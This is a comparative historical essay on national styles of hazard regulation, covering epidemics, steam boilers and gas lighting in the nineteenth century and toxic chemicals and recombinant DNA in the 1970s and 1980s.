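Baldwin (1999) compares Britain, France, Germany and Sweden from 1830 to 1930 and argues that geoepidemiology, a country's place in the path of an epidemic, explains their responses better than type of government does. At the start of his last chapter, *The politics of prevention*, he also rules out differences in medical knowledge as an explanation, since scientists in all these countries knew much the same things. He has since extended his argument to AIDS and Covid-19.

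According to Wu, Baldwin's explanation has four parts: geography, commercial interests, administrative capacity and learning. Geography affected learning because cholera moved from east to west in the early 1830s, so Sweden, France and Britain could watch what happened in Russia, Austria and Prussia. They saw that complete quarantine was unnecessary and impossible to enforce, so they relied more on domestic sanitation while keeping some border quarantine.

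Baldwin treats quarantine as partly the choice of states too poor or poorly staffed to do anything else. Sewers were expensive and needed engineers, surveyors and local officials, whereas a cordon mainly needed soldiers, whom every monarchy already had. These states also feared unrest, and Wu reports that policy in the supposedly authoritarian countries swung back and forth with the public's reaction. British sanitary reformers, meanwhile, sent inspectors from house to house, which a family might reasonably have found more intrusive than a quarantine station hundreds of miles away.

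Ackerknecht argued that a country's liberal or autocratic political tradition produced its strategy against disease. Baldwin argues that geography, trade and administrative capacity produced the strategy, which then helped to produce the political tradition. On his account, Britain became more attached to liberal government partly because it was able to manage without cordons, and its liberalism was not the reason it chose sanitation.

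Both theories predict that liberal countries will tend to have liberal disease policies, so that pattern can't show which is right. A change in the disease's route is a better test. Cholera had always approached Europe overland until 1865, when, as Hardy notes, it came by sea from Egypt. If geography matters, strictness should have moved from the countries on the eastern land route to those on the Mediterranean. The list from 1883 roughly fits this, with Italy, France and Spain now the strictest.

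Geography can't explain everything in the list. The same report mentions several cases in the London docks and one at Le Havre, so the disease could reach Britain as well as France, yet France detained travellers for three weeks and England did not detain them at all. Trade explains that difference better, since British ships made up most of the traffic through the Suez Canal and had the most to lose from delays there.

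The claim that disease policy shaped political tradition is much harder to test. Testing it would require evidence that people carried an attitude from epidemics into other areas of politics. Even if a country was consistently liberal, that doesn't show where the attitude started.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is a useful check because it was already present all over Europe, so no country could watch its neighbours deal with it first. There was also a vaccine, made from cowpox, which Edward Jenner had introduced at the end of the eighteenth century. Vaccination competed for a time with inoculation, which used material from smallpox itself. *Issues in the Anti-Vaccination Movement in England* notes that the London Inoculation Hospital continued inoculating its in-patients until 1821.

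Sweden made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1816. England and Wales required parents to have their infants vaccinated from 1853. Prussia was strict about cholera but had no general vaccination law until the new German Empire passed one in 1874. That law required infants to be vaccinated and schoolchildren to be revaccinated at about twelve, except on medical grounds. France made vaccination and revaccination compulsory in 1902.

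By then Britain was retreating from compulsory vaccination. An Act of 1898 let parents avoid the penalties if they convinced magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. From 1907 a written declaration was enough, so vaccination became voluntary in practice.

Ackerknecht's thesis explains Britain's retreat from compulsory vaccination better than its introduction, since liberal England compelled parents to vaccinate about twenty years before Prussia did. British opponents objected mainly to compulsion, whereas German opponents concentrated on the vaccine, which suggests that a liberal tradition contributed to the retreat. But Baldwin, in Wu's summary, blames the retreat on poor vaccine and poorly trained vaccinators, while Germany ran its programme well enough to keep it.

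The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on liberal tradition. *Issues in the Anti-Vaccination Movement in England* notes that the movement went against a growing British willingness to let the state intervene. In 1885 the politician George Goschen remarked that the old saying that men cannot be made sober by Act of Parliament now sounded like nonsense. If a general liberal tradition was behind the resistance to vaccination, the resistance should have weakened as that tradition declined.

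Sanitationist beliefs may have had a more direct effect. Some sanitationists held that vaccination was pointless because, unless living conditions improved, a child saved from smallpox would die of measles or typhoid instead. That argument came from the fight against filth, so this is plausibly a case of one disease affecting the response to another.

### Syphilis

For most of the nineteenth century, the main European states tried to control venereal disease by controlling prostitutes. Under this system, known as regulation, prostitutes but not their male customers had to undergo regular medical examinations, and the police often made the women live in brothels. According to *Fighting Venereal Diseases* (Blom, 2006), the French system lasted from the Napoleonic wars until 1960.

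Britain adopted a form of regulation in 1864. Under the first of the Contagious Diseases Acts, police in certain ports and garrison towns could have women they suspected of prostitution examined and, if infected, confined to hospital. Christian groups thought the system condoned vice, and women's organisations objected that it held women to a different standard from men. Parliament repealed the Acts in 1886, although Blom gives 1885.

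Governments outside Britain often replaced the regulation of prostitution with another form of compulsion. Sweden's law of 1918 abolished regulation and required everyone with a venereal disease, male or female, to accept free treatment. According to Blom, the wider Scandinavian system included compulsory reporting of cases, tracing of sexual contacts and, if necessary, forced hospital treatment. A German law of 1927 made treatment compulsory for all infected people and allowed officials to confine those who refused. Britain's Act of 1917 instead set up free, confidential and voluntary treatment, and hundreds of centres opened.

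Blom attributes Britain's choice to a stronger respect for civil liberties than on the Continent, which is an explanation from tradition. Some British opinion supports it. *Problems of Venereal Disease* (1920) reports that a voluntary committee argued that year that persuasion would do more for morals than penal laws. But not everyone in Britain thought compulsion was foreign to the country. *Liverpool and Venereal Disease* (1921) describes a bill from the city's council that would have obliged patients to complete their treatment and made it a crime to infect someone knowingly.

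Wu finds a different reason in Baldwin's account. Religious and feminist campaigners had made venereal disease a moral question in Britain, so many people felt that a government that managed it would be complicit in vice. This feeling could lead to a hands-off policy even if the British had no general love of liberty.

Scandinavia was also less uniform than Baldwin's phrase "the Scandinavian *Sonderweg*" (special path) suggests. *Medicine and morality* (2010) reports that Denmark passed a national law on new principles in 1906, while Norway relied on an 1888 by-law in its capital and had no national law until 1947. *Ida Blom, Medicine, Morality and Political Culture* (2013), a review of Blom's later book, notes that scholars had often assumed Sweden was typical of the region. In *Contagion and Cultural Perceptions of Accepted Behaviour* (2007), Blom suggests that the Nordic laws may have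 differed because the countries differed in how common the disease was and in their political and economic circumstances.

### Did each country keep one style?

| | Cholera | Smallpox | Syphilis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | Quarantine in 1831, then sanitation and port inspection | Compulsory vaccination from 1853, exemption for objectors from 1898 | Regulated prostitution from 1864 to 1886, voluntary treatment from 1917 |
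| **Germany** | Cordons in Prussia in 1831, milder rules by the 1880s | Compulsory vaccination from 1874 | Regulated prostitution, then compulsory treatment from 1927 |
| **France** | Fairly relaxed at first, strict quarantine by the 1880s | Compulsory vaccination from 1902 | Regulated prostitution until 1960 |
| **Sweden** | Border quarantine with sanitation inland | Compulsory vaccination from 1816 | Regulated prostitution, then compulsory treatment from 1918 |

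In 1870, English parents could be fined for not vaccinating their children and English police sent women for medical examination, while Prussia had no general vaccination law. By 1930, Britain seemed to rely on consent, and Germany and Sweden on compulsion. Of the four countries, Sweden looks the most consistent on smallpox and syphilis, and France changed the most on cholera.

The consistency that exists is weak evidence for national traditions, since all three diseases are infectious. The reversals are stronger evidence against them, because a lasting tradition should have prevented at least some of these changes.

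### Objections to Baldwin

Some reviewers think Baldwin ends up closer to Ackerknecht than he intends. Wu finds Baldwin's criticism of Ackerknecht too mild and his conclusion unclear, and says he eventually accepts again the idea that politics determines prevention. A *Metascience* reviewer quoted by the book's publisher likewise says Baldwin returns to Ackerknecht's thesis "with a certain amount of sympathy". Wu also complains that the book contains so much information that it sometimes strays from its theme, for instance by bringing AIDS into the chapter on syphilis.

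A more serious difficulty is that Sweden made vaccination compulsory, and France began to regulate prostitution, before cholera reached either country, so they can't have learned to use compulsion from cholera. Baldwin could reply that they learned it from earlier epidemics such as plague, but an explanation that goes further back is harder to check.

Baldwin's argument also allows tradition a larger role than the contrast with Ackerknecht suggests. If a country's experience of cholera influenced how it later treated syphilis, then an inherited habit affected its response, wherever the habit came from. Baldwin notes that people in the nineteenth century drew analogies between quarantine, vaccination and the regulation of prostitution, so campaigners who had fought one could reuse their arguments against another.

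## Steam boilers and gas lighting in the nineteenth century

Unlike cholera, a steam boiler had an identifiable owner and location, so a government could set rules for it before an accident happened. Boiler explosions also didn't spread from one country to the next. Baldwin thinks a state's place in the path of an epidemic strongly influenced its response to cholera, but this can't explain why France, Britain, Germany and the United States each treated boilers differently.

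### Why boilers exploded

The first steam engines used steam at or below atmospheric pressure, so their boilers didn't need to be strong. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, believed that some boilers had wooden shells hooped like barrels. High-pressure engines, which spread after 1800, were smaller and more powerful, but they needed boilers strong enough to hold the steam in.

Most of the danger in a steam boiler came from the water. At 110 pounds per square inch, a limit American law later set, water boils at about 170°C instead of 100°C. If a plate tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once. Marten, the chief engineer of a British boiler insurance company, pointed out that this could happen at a boiler's ordinary working pressure once corrosion had weakened the metal enough.

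By 1866 he had collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could suggest a cause for 649 of them. The most common were worn or corroded metal (145), excessive pressure (137), faulty construction or neglected repairs (125), collapsed internal tubes (119) and overheating, usually because the water had run low (114). No single cause accounted for a quarter of the 649, so a rule against any one of them would not have prevented most explosions.

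Engineers disagreed for decades about why boilers exploded. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the 19th Century*, notes that some boilers burst while their pressure was falling, which led to a theory that the water had floated on a bubble of overheated steam and then dropped onto the hot metal. As late as 1866, a Leicester jury accepted the idea that steam could split into its component gases and detonate.

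The victims of boiler explosions often had nothing to do with the engine. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* opens with a boiler that burst at a bobbin factory next to a school and crushed eight children to death. In 1855 the French lawyer Eugène Huzar wrote of railway disasters that accidents used to kill individuals, but science had made such deaths "epidemic".

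### State engineers in France

France had required permits for dangerous or unhealthy workshops since 1810. An ordinance of 1823 extended this requirement to high-pressure steam engines. The boiler also had to pass a test at several times its working pressure and carry safety valves and plugs of a soft alloy that would melt before the boiler overheated. Further rules in 1843 covered matters such as the thickness of boiler plates.

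The government assigned inspection to its mining engineers, an existing corps of state officials. According to Fressoz, they kept a register of boilers, inspected each one every year and investigated explosions in detail. A central commission collated their reports, while members of the Academy of Sciences measured how steam pressure rises with temperature to make the rules more accurate. Fressoz compares this system to a vast laboratory in which the state tested its own regulations on working boilers.

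This is about as close as any of the four countries came to following an established tradition, since both the engineers and the permit existed before the problem did. The tradition still changed in 1865, when a decree let owners of boilers on land declare them to the authorities instead of waiting for a permit.

### Juries and insurers in Britain

Britain had more steam engines than any other country and was slow to regulate them. After a fatal explosion in London in 1815, a parliamentary committee recommended in 1817 that boilers be made of wrought iron, inspected and tested, and each fitted with two safety valves. Parliament did not make these recommendations law for factories, but from 1846 it required owners of passenger ships to have the hull and machinery surveyed twice a year.

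On land, the main public response to boiler explosions was the coroner's inquest, in which a jury decided how someone had died. After an explosion killed fourteen people at Bolton, the engineer William Fairbairn gave evidence about defects in the boiler. According to Electric Scotland, the jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against one of the firm's partners and asked for Fairbairn's report to be sent to the Home Secretary so that Parliament might consider the subject.

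Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers set up their own association in 1854, which inspected its members' boilers for a fee. Commercial insurers soon began inspecting boilers too, since preventing explosions reduced the claims they had to pay.

Private inspectors had less reason than government inspectors to share what they learned. Marten complained in 1866 that the associations' published reports left out the names of places, so nobody could tell which explosion a report described. When he published his own company's records in 1872, he left out the names of firms because he thought them unnecessary. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 dealt with this weakness by requiring owners to report explosions and letting the Board of Trade investigate them. Parliament didn't require regular examination of factory boilers in general until 1901, and even then the examiner could work for an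 insurer.

### Gas in Paris and London

Gas lighting gives a second comparison between France and Britain. Gasworks heated coal to release gas, stored it in large tanks called gasholders, and piped it to streets and buildings. The gas could explode or poison people, and a supply failure could leave a crowded theatre in sudden darkness.

London had a public gasworks by 1813, and Paris followed later. Frederick Winsor founded an early gas company in Paris in 1817, but it had to dissolve in 1819, according to Vázquez-Fariñas in *The Regulation and Expansion of the Gas Industry*. In the 1820s another company built a gasholder in the fashionable Faubourg-Poissonnière that held 200,000 cubic feet, ten times as much as the largest in London.

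Opponents of the gasholder said that one malfunction could destroy Paris, and recalled that a gunpowder factory at Grenelle had exploded in 1794, causing more than a thousand casualties. They added that insurers would cover neither the gasholder nor the houses around it. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some of whom had invested in gas, replied that an explosion would be disastrous but was practically impossible. The government allowed the gasholder but imposed strict technical requirements, which Fressoz thinks were meant to make the academicians' assurance believable.

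In London, gas companies obtained powers from Parliament and largely managed safety themselves. The chemist Humphry Davy warned a House of Commons inquiry in 1823 that small experiments were a poor guide to equipment 100,000 times larger, but no general safety law followed. Fressoz (2007), in *The Gas Lighting Controversy*, finds that French and English experts also used contrasting methods to assess the risk, and he traces this to their different ideas of what made a judgement objective.

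France and Britain each treated gas much as they treated boilers, with state norms in France and mostly private management in Britain. This gives some support to the strong claim about tradition, though both hazards involved vessels that could explode and both mattered to the same industrialists.

French regulation wasn't all the work of state experts either. Around Marseilles, fumes from soda factories damaged vines and olive trees, but officials sided with the factories, so landowners went to court. Fressoz reports that in the 1820s about ten percent of civil cases in the Marseilles and Aix tribunals were against chemical manufacturers. Damages became so expensive that one manufacturer dug half-mile tunnels through chalk hills to trap the acid. This use of lawsuits resembles regulation in the modern United States, but the case alone doesn't show that France generally preferred to regulate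 this way.

### Owners' associations in Germany

The German states at first regulated steam boilers more as France did than as Britain did. Prussia required a permit for steam engines from 1831, and a law of 1856 added periodic inspection by officials. The trade code of 1869, which later applied throughout the German Empire, also required a licence to install a boiler.

After a boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery in 1865, local boiler owners founded an inspection association modeled on the one in Manchester. Similar associations followed across Germany. A Prussian law of 1872 let owners who belonged to an approved association use its engineers in place of the state's inspectors. Owners preferred an engineer they paid for and could consult, while the state saved the cost of inspectors and kept the power to approve the associations.

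Germany adopted an institution that British businessmen had created partly to keep the state out, and made it part of the state's system. The German associations later inspected lifts, electrical installations and motor vehicles, and in the 1930s they became the Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association), or TÜV. Private bodies now commonly check compliance with public rules under the European Union's product-safety law as well.

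### The American steamboat laws

In the United States, the first boilers to cause public alarm were on steamboats. The great majority of these explosions happened at or near docks. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain that a boat kept up steam while it loaded, but the pump that supplied water to its boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the metal that the water no longer covered.

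Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, describes these laws as virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within its own state. Only Congress could regulate a boat traveling from Pittsburgh to New Orleans.

Congress first responded to boiler explosions by paying for research. After the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about sixty people, the Treasury funded a study by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. The institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry and showed that a boiler can explode without a sudden rise in pressure, and that water does not break down into explosive gases inside it. But the report had a separate printing of only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

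In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and in July Congress passed the first federal safety regulation. It had several weaknesses:

- Federal judges appointed the inspectors, though few judges knew anything about boilers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, adds that the people who did know often had a financial interest in steamboats, which disqualified them.
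- The act required inspections twice a year but gave no criteria for them. Inspectors could merely look at a boiler, which seldom reveals whether it will hold.
- The owner paid the inspector five dollars per inspection, and the inspector had no other income from the job. A strict inspector could therefore expect less business.
- An explosion counted as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

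The U.S. Congress passed a much more detailed act on 30 August 1852, about a month after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson killed at least seventy people. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working limit. Testing with cold water is safer than testing with steam because cold water doesn't expand violently when a plate gives way. A new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch iron plates had a working limit of 110 pounds per square inch, so it was tested at 165.

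The act also required boilers to hold enough water even when the boat was stopped, which addressed the explosions at docks. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, renewable each year, which inspectors could revoke for negligence. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors on government salaries. Local boards carried out most inspections, and customs officers refused papers to any passenger steamer that had not passed.

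### Did the laws work?

The historian of technology John G. Burke made the best-known claim about these laws in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). He argued that leaving safety to the owners' self-interest failed, and that public outcry and pressure from scientists and engineers gradually overcame American resistance to federal regulation.

Burke could count deaths, but he couldn't say how dangerous a journey was because he had no good estimate of how far people travelled. Langlois and colleagues used newer estimates for the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries. Multiplying their yearly rates by the distances gives the following totals, which count each mile travelled by each passenger or crew member once.

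| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–1846 | 67 | 502 | 71 |
| 1847–1852 | 84 | 1,055 | 107 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than 70 percent after both the weak act of 1838 and its successor of 1852, so a simple comparison would make them look about equally effective. Langlois and colleagues therefore estimated the long-term trend and tested whether either law coincided with a further drop, allowing for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. They detected no effect from the 1838 act but did detect one from the 1852 act. That effect disappeared when they reran the test as if the 1852 act had passed in 1848 or 1850.

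They conclude that Burke exaggerated the failure of the unregulated system, because travel had been getting safer from the beginning. This is right about the 1830s but less convincing about the years just before 1852. Explosions per billion miles fell only from 9.5 in 1839–1846 to 8.5 in 1847–1852, and the death rate rose. Annual deaths nearly tripled, which is probably what the public noticed.

The law's effect is also hard to separate from that of better technology. In the years before 1852, more boats adopted a pump that could feed the boiler while the boat was standing still, along with better gauges and stronger boiler ends. The researchers project that without the law, the explosion rate would have been more than four times higher than it was in 1853 but less than twice as high in 1860. If so, the act mainly hastened improvements that would have come anyway. But the projection assumes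 that safety would have kept improving, which the previous decade makes doubtful.

Early praise for the law was too generous. One of its supporters wrote in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger on the Mississippi system had died since it took effect in January 1853. Figures for the western rivers show that explosions killed ten passengers and crew in 1853 and 114 in 1854. These figures do not cover the *Sultana*, which had a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people on board when it exploded in April 1865. Over 1,700 people died, about three times as many as died in all the explosions from 1853 to 1860. In 1871 Congress gave the inspection service stronger central control.

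### Following a tradition or starting one

| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **France, 1823** | Existing: state mining engineers | Familiar permit, with new tests and technical norms |
| **Britain, to 1882** | Existing coroners, and new private associations and insurers | Familiar inquests, and new private inspection |
| **Germany, 1831–1872** | Existing officials, then new owners' associations | Familiar official controls, then an inspection scheme from Britain |
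| **United States, 1838** | Existing: federal judges, who appointed inspectors | Familiar liability, with new but vague inspections |
| **United States, 1852** | Mostly new: a federal inspectorate under the Treasury | New tests and licences for engineers, enforced through familiar ship's papers |

The first American law fits the limited-government tradition of its time fairly well. It relied on judges and lawsuits, and Langlois and colleagues note that Democrats, who more often opposed regulation, tended to prefer measures that took effect after an accident. In 1852 Congress dropped the presumption that an explosion proved negligence and relied instead on officials with wide discretion. An owner who disagreed with the local inspectors could appeal to a supervising inspector, so lawyers had a smaller role than they do in Kagan and Axelrad's account of American regulation.

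Many western shipowners supported even this break, partly because the government would pay for the inspections. The new system also built on an old federal power, since customs officers already issued papers to ships. The change from 1838 to 1852 fits process sequencing, in which each law reacts to the faults of the last, better than it fits increasing returns.

Burke treats the steamboat laws as the start of a federal tradition of safety regulation, but Congress didn't extend them to factory boilers. Insurers took the lead on factory boiler safety, as they did in Britain. According to Design World, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began work the year after the *Sultana* disaster, and its inspectors promoted higher standards.

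According to Meier's *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, a committee of the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association met the steamboat inspectors in 1903 to press for a complete revision of the federal rules. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and two years later the state introduced its own boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915, which states and cities gradually wrote into law. An American boiler therefore came under federal inspectors on a river and under a mixture of insurers, engineers and state officials on land, a difference at least as large as the one between France and Britain.

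Germany is better evidence that a response to boilers created a tradition. Once the associations had engineers, offices and fees from their members, giving them cars to inspect was cheaper than founding another body. They also did work that state inspectors would otherwise have done, so the state had fewer inspectors of its own when new machines needed inspection.

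## Toxic chemicals and gene splicing, 1970–1990

Around 1970, rich democracies passed many similar laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste. *Environmental Goals and Science Policy*, a review of environmental law in several countries, calls the pattern "most remarkable for the overall symmetry of responses". By contrast, France and Britain had written very different rules for steam boilers a century and a half earlier. Because the new statutes looked alike, scholars interested in national differences had to study how officials wrote and enforced the detailed rules.

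Several new studies found that American regulation was far more stringent and adversarial than Western Europe's. This contradicted earlier comparative studies, which, as Melnick (1986) recalls in *Exceptional Regulation*, had usually described Americans as attached to the free market and suspicious of large government.

### Negotiation in Britain, rules in America

Vogel's *National styles of regulation* (1986), one of the books Melnick reviewed, compares environmental policy in Britain and the United States. British inspectors negotiated with each factory over what it could reasonably do, given its costs and location, and they seldom prosecuted. They had worked this way since the nineteenth century, when Parliament set up an inspectorate to control acid fumes from soda works. The U.S. Congress instead wrote uniform standards and deadlines into law, and agencies enforced them with penalties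 and lawsuits. Firms mostly cooperated with regulators in Britain but often fought them in the United States.

Vogel concluded that the stricter American approach had not been more effective, and that the United States and Britain had made broadly similar progress against pollution. The finding is important but hard to prove, because Britain's air, for example, also became cleaner when households switched from coal to gas, which had little to do with how inspectors treated factories.

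*Controlling chemicals* (Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen, 1985) widened the comparison to the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. It covered toxic substances such as pesticides, food additives and chemicals that cause cancer. The four governments used very different procedures but often reached similar decisions, and the Americans spent much more time and money on the process.

Brickman, in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (1984), explains that an American agency must publish any proposal to restrict a chemical and let anyone comment on it. Congress can question the agency's officials, the White House budget office can review the rule, and anyone who loses can go to court. Because so many people can challenge the decision, the agency needs a scientific case that will survive attack. Its opponents hire their own scientists to find flaws in it.

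In 1978, for example, the federal workplace-safety agency cut the legal limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of air to one. Industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not shown that the old one left workers at significant risk. In 1987 the agency adopted the same limit again, with a much fuller analysis of the risk.

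European governments relied more on standing committees, whose members came from industry, universities, the civil service and often the unions. On a French committee that assessed the environmental effects of chemicals, one member wrote a report and the full committee then recommended a decision, a process that took a few months. Members had reason to compromise because they would lose influence if the committee stopped working. European ministers could also count on a majority in parliament, and courts intervened less often. Officials could therefore rely on the authority of their office and had less need for elaborate scientific arguments.

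Brickman sees advantages in both approaches. The European approach limits conflict, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a committee followed the evidence or struck a bargain. The American approach produces more information and makes it harder for a few insiders to monopolise expertise. It also exposes every uncertainty, so American institutions, in his words, "both place science on a pedestal and work to knock it off".

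An observer can check how courts and parliaments work without looking at chemicals policy, so his explanation isn't circular. In her comparative study of cancer-causing chemicals, Jasanoff attributes the differences to each country's political culture. She may be right, but political culture is harder to observe independently of the policies it is supposed to explain.

### How old is adversarial legalism?

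The American approach in these comparisons is adversarial legalism, which relies on lawyers and lawsuits. In the opening chapter of Kagan and Axelrad's book, Kagan distinguishes the content of a country's laws from its legal procedures. Trade and treaties push countries toward similar standards, but they seem to have less effect on how countries write statutes, punish violations and settle disputes. He calls the costs of lawyers, studies, insurance and delay under American procedures "friction costs". Most American disputes still end in informal settlements, partly because litigation is so expensive and frightening.

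The American habit of fighting over safety rules in court was still fairly new when scholars began to describe it as a national style, so calling it a tradition is questionable. The habit seems to date mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, although the division of power between Congress, the president and the courts is as old as the Constitution. Brickman wrote in 1984 that the role of the courts had grown steadily over the previous fifteen years. The steamboat law of 1852 had left lawyers much less to do.

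*The politics of precaution*, a later book by Vogel, finds that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990. This is compatible with the earlier finding of similar progress, since strict rules don't protect people while lawsuits delay them, and a lenient rule may work well if firms obey it. But few of these comparisons measured how much of a chemical people breathed or ate, so the evidence that protection was equal is weaker than the evidence that procedures differed.

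### A hazard without a disaster

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, joins DNA from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at specific points and leave ends that stick to other cut ends. Biologists can use these enzymes to put a gene from a virus or an animal into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides.

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a telephone call from another biologist, Robert Pollack, who objected that the virus's genes could end up in a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Others worried about making bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments.

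About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with two kinds of safeguards. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as airlocks and special ventilation. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria or viruses that can't survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought some experiments were too dangerous to do at all.

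Taylor, who was an official at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, remarks in *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms* on how unusual it was for scientists to ask for a halt to their own work before anyone had been hurt. At the Executive, progress had more often followed a disaster. Regulation of gene splicing was thus precautionary in both Britain and the United States, so a recent catastrophe can't explain the differences between them. The two countries also acquired the technology at about the same time and drew on the same advice from Asilomar.

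### Conditions on American grants

The American scientists asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for much of their research, to write the rules. Its guidelines of June 1976 assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment. They originally bound only research that NIH supported, but other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

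The guidelines were soft law that NIH enforced through its research grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad using recombinant DNA without permission. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years, according to LeRoy Walters, a member of the NIH advisory committee, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

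The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, preferred guidelines to laws because he thought scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily. He wanted to create nothing new beyond an advisory committee, because scientists already knew and supported decisions by panels of NIH experts. This is unusually direct evidence of an official choosing a regulatory approach because it was familiar.

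The local committees that oversaw experiments at each university also had a close precedent. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* describes a 1974 law that required local boards to review federally funded research on human subjects.

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought an agency could not impartially regulate research that it also paid for. Many people outside science objected too. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop the research until NIH had published a full study of its environmental effects. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, a citizens' board held public meetings twice a week in the autumn of 1976. The city then passed an ordinance that added a local biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal guidelines.

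Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on gene splicing between 1976 and 1979, some of which would have required licences for laboratories. Two major bills passed full committees but never reached a floor vote in either house. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright (1994) describes biomedical researchers as an "affected industry", since they had as much to lose from regulation as any manufacturer. If one of the stronger bills had passed, scholars might now cite gene splicing as a typical case of American legalism.

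Without a statute, there was a gap in the rules for private companies. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies used their powers to make companies follow the guidelines. But Johnson wrote in 1982 that most companies complied voluntarily, and a 1980 bill would have required companies outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work. That bill would have had little purpose if agencies could already make those companies follow the guidelines.

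### Notification in British workplaces

Britain could have relied on its research funders too. In 1974 the Medical Research Council told its staff to observe the moratorium. A government working party under Lord Ashby then concluded that the technology could bring enormous benefits if scientists took proper care. A second group, under Robert Williams, recommended requiring anyone doing this work to notify the Health and Safety Executive.

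The Executive could enforce such a rule because the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied to almost every employer. Earlier laws mainly covered factories and gave factory inspectors little authority over university laboratories.

The Act's general duty was to protect people as far as "reasonably practicable", an old legal standard that weighs the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. Taylor says that the Executive saw nothing special about recombinant DNA, and that its predecessor, the Factory Inspectorate, had used notification in various industries. His account also suggests that officials chose a familiar tool, although he was looking back from about 1990 and defending his own organisation's system.

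In 1976 the education secretary, Shirley Williams, set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, lists the group's first thirteen members, most of them scientists or doctors, with one each from the drug company Beecham and the chemical company ICI. The group came to include members representing the public interest and four nominees of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

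Companies worried that union nominees would see their secrets. In December 1977 the group decided that only members who had signed a confidentiality declaration and had no conflicting interest could review commercially sensitive proposals. Hansard (1978) records that an MP asked by what authority the chairman had banned the TUC's representatives. By a meeting on 16 February, according to Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation*, three of the four representatives had signed and were taking part.

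Hansard's *Genetic Engineering and Manipulation* reports that ministers told Parliament about talks with Glaxo, Pfizer and four other companies over industry's reluctance to notify experiments voluntarily. Notification became compulsory for both companies and universities on 1 August 1978.

| Response | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, 1976** | Existing: NIH, with a new advisory committee | Familiar conditions on grants, with new containment levels |
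| **Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1977** | Existing city council, with a new biohazards committee | Familiar local ordinance and inspections |
| **Britain, 1976–1978** | Mostly existing: the safety inspectorate, with a new advisory group | Familiar notification and inspection, with new containment levels |

Workplace-safety law and conditions on research grants don't fully explain why the two countries differed, because both were available in each. The United States had passed its own workplace-safety law in 1970, and Britain could have attached conditions to grants. Wright gives more weight to the greater influence of unions in Britain, which made laboratory safety a question of workers' rights. In the United States, the scientists who raised the alarm also proposed the regulator, and they naturally chose one they knew. Each country's options came from its existing institutions, but organised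 interests seem to have strongly influenced which one it used.

The result only partly fits the national styles in the literature. Britain's group discussed applications in private and brought the main interests together, much like the European committees Brickman describes. The American committee met in public, and critics went to Congress, city councils and the courts. But Britain had a binding national law, while the supposedly legalistic United States relied on guidelines.

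### How both countries relaxed

The NIH guidelines took longer to change than Fredrickson had hoped. The 1976 version had no procedure for revising itself, and Walters thinks this may have caused more trouble than its initial strictness. A new version in December 1978 added a procedure and eased some requirements. After that, changes came quickly:

- In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment level for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of bacterium that about 80 percent of all studies used.
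- In July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 altogether.
- In February 1982 its advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

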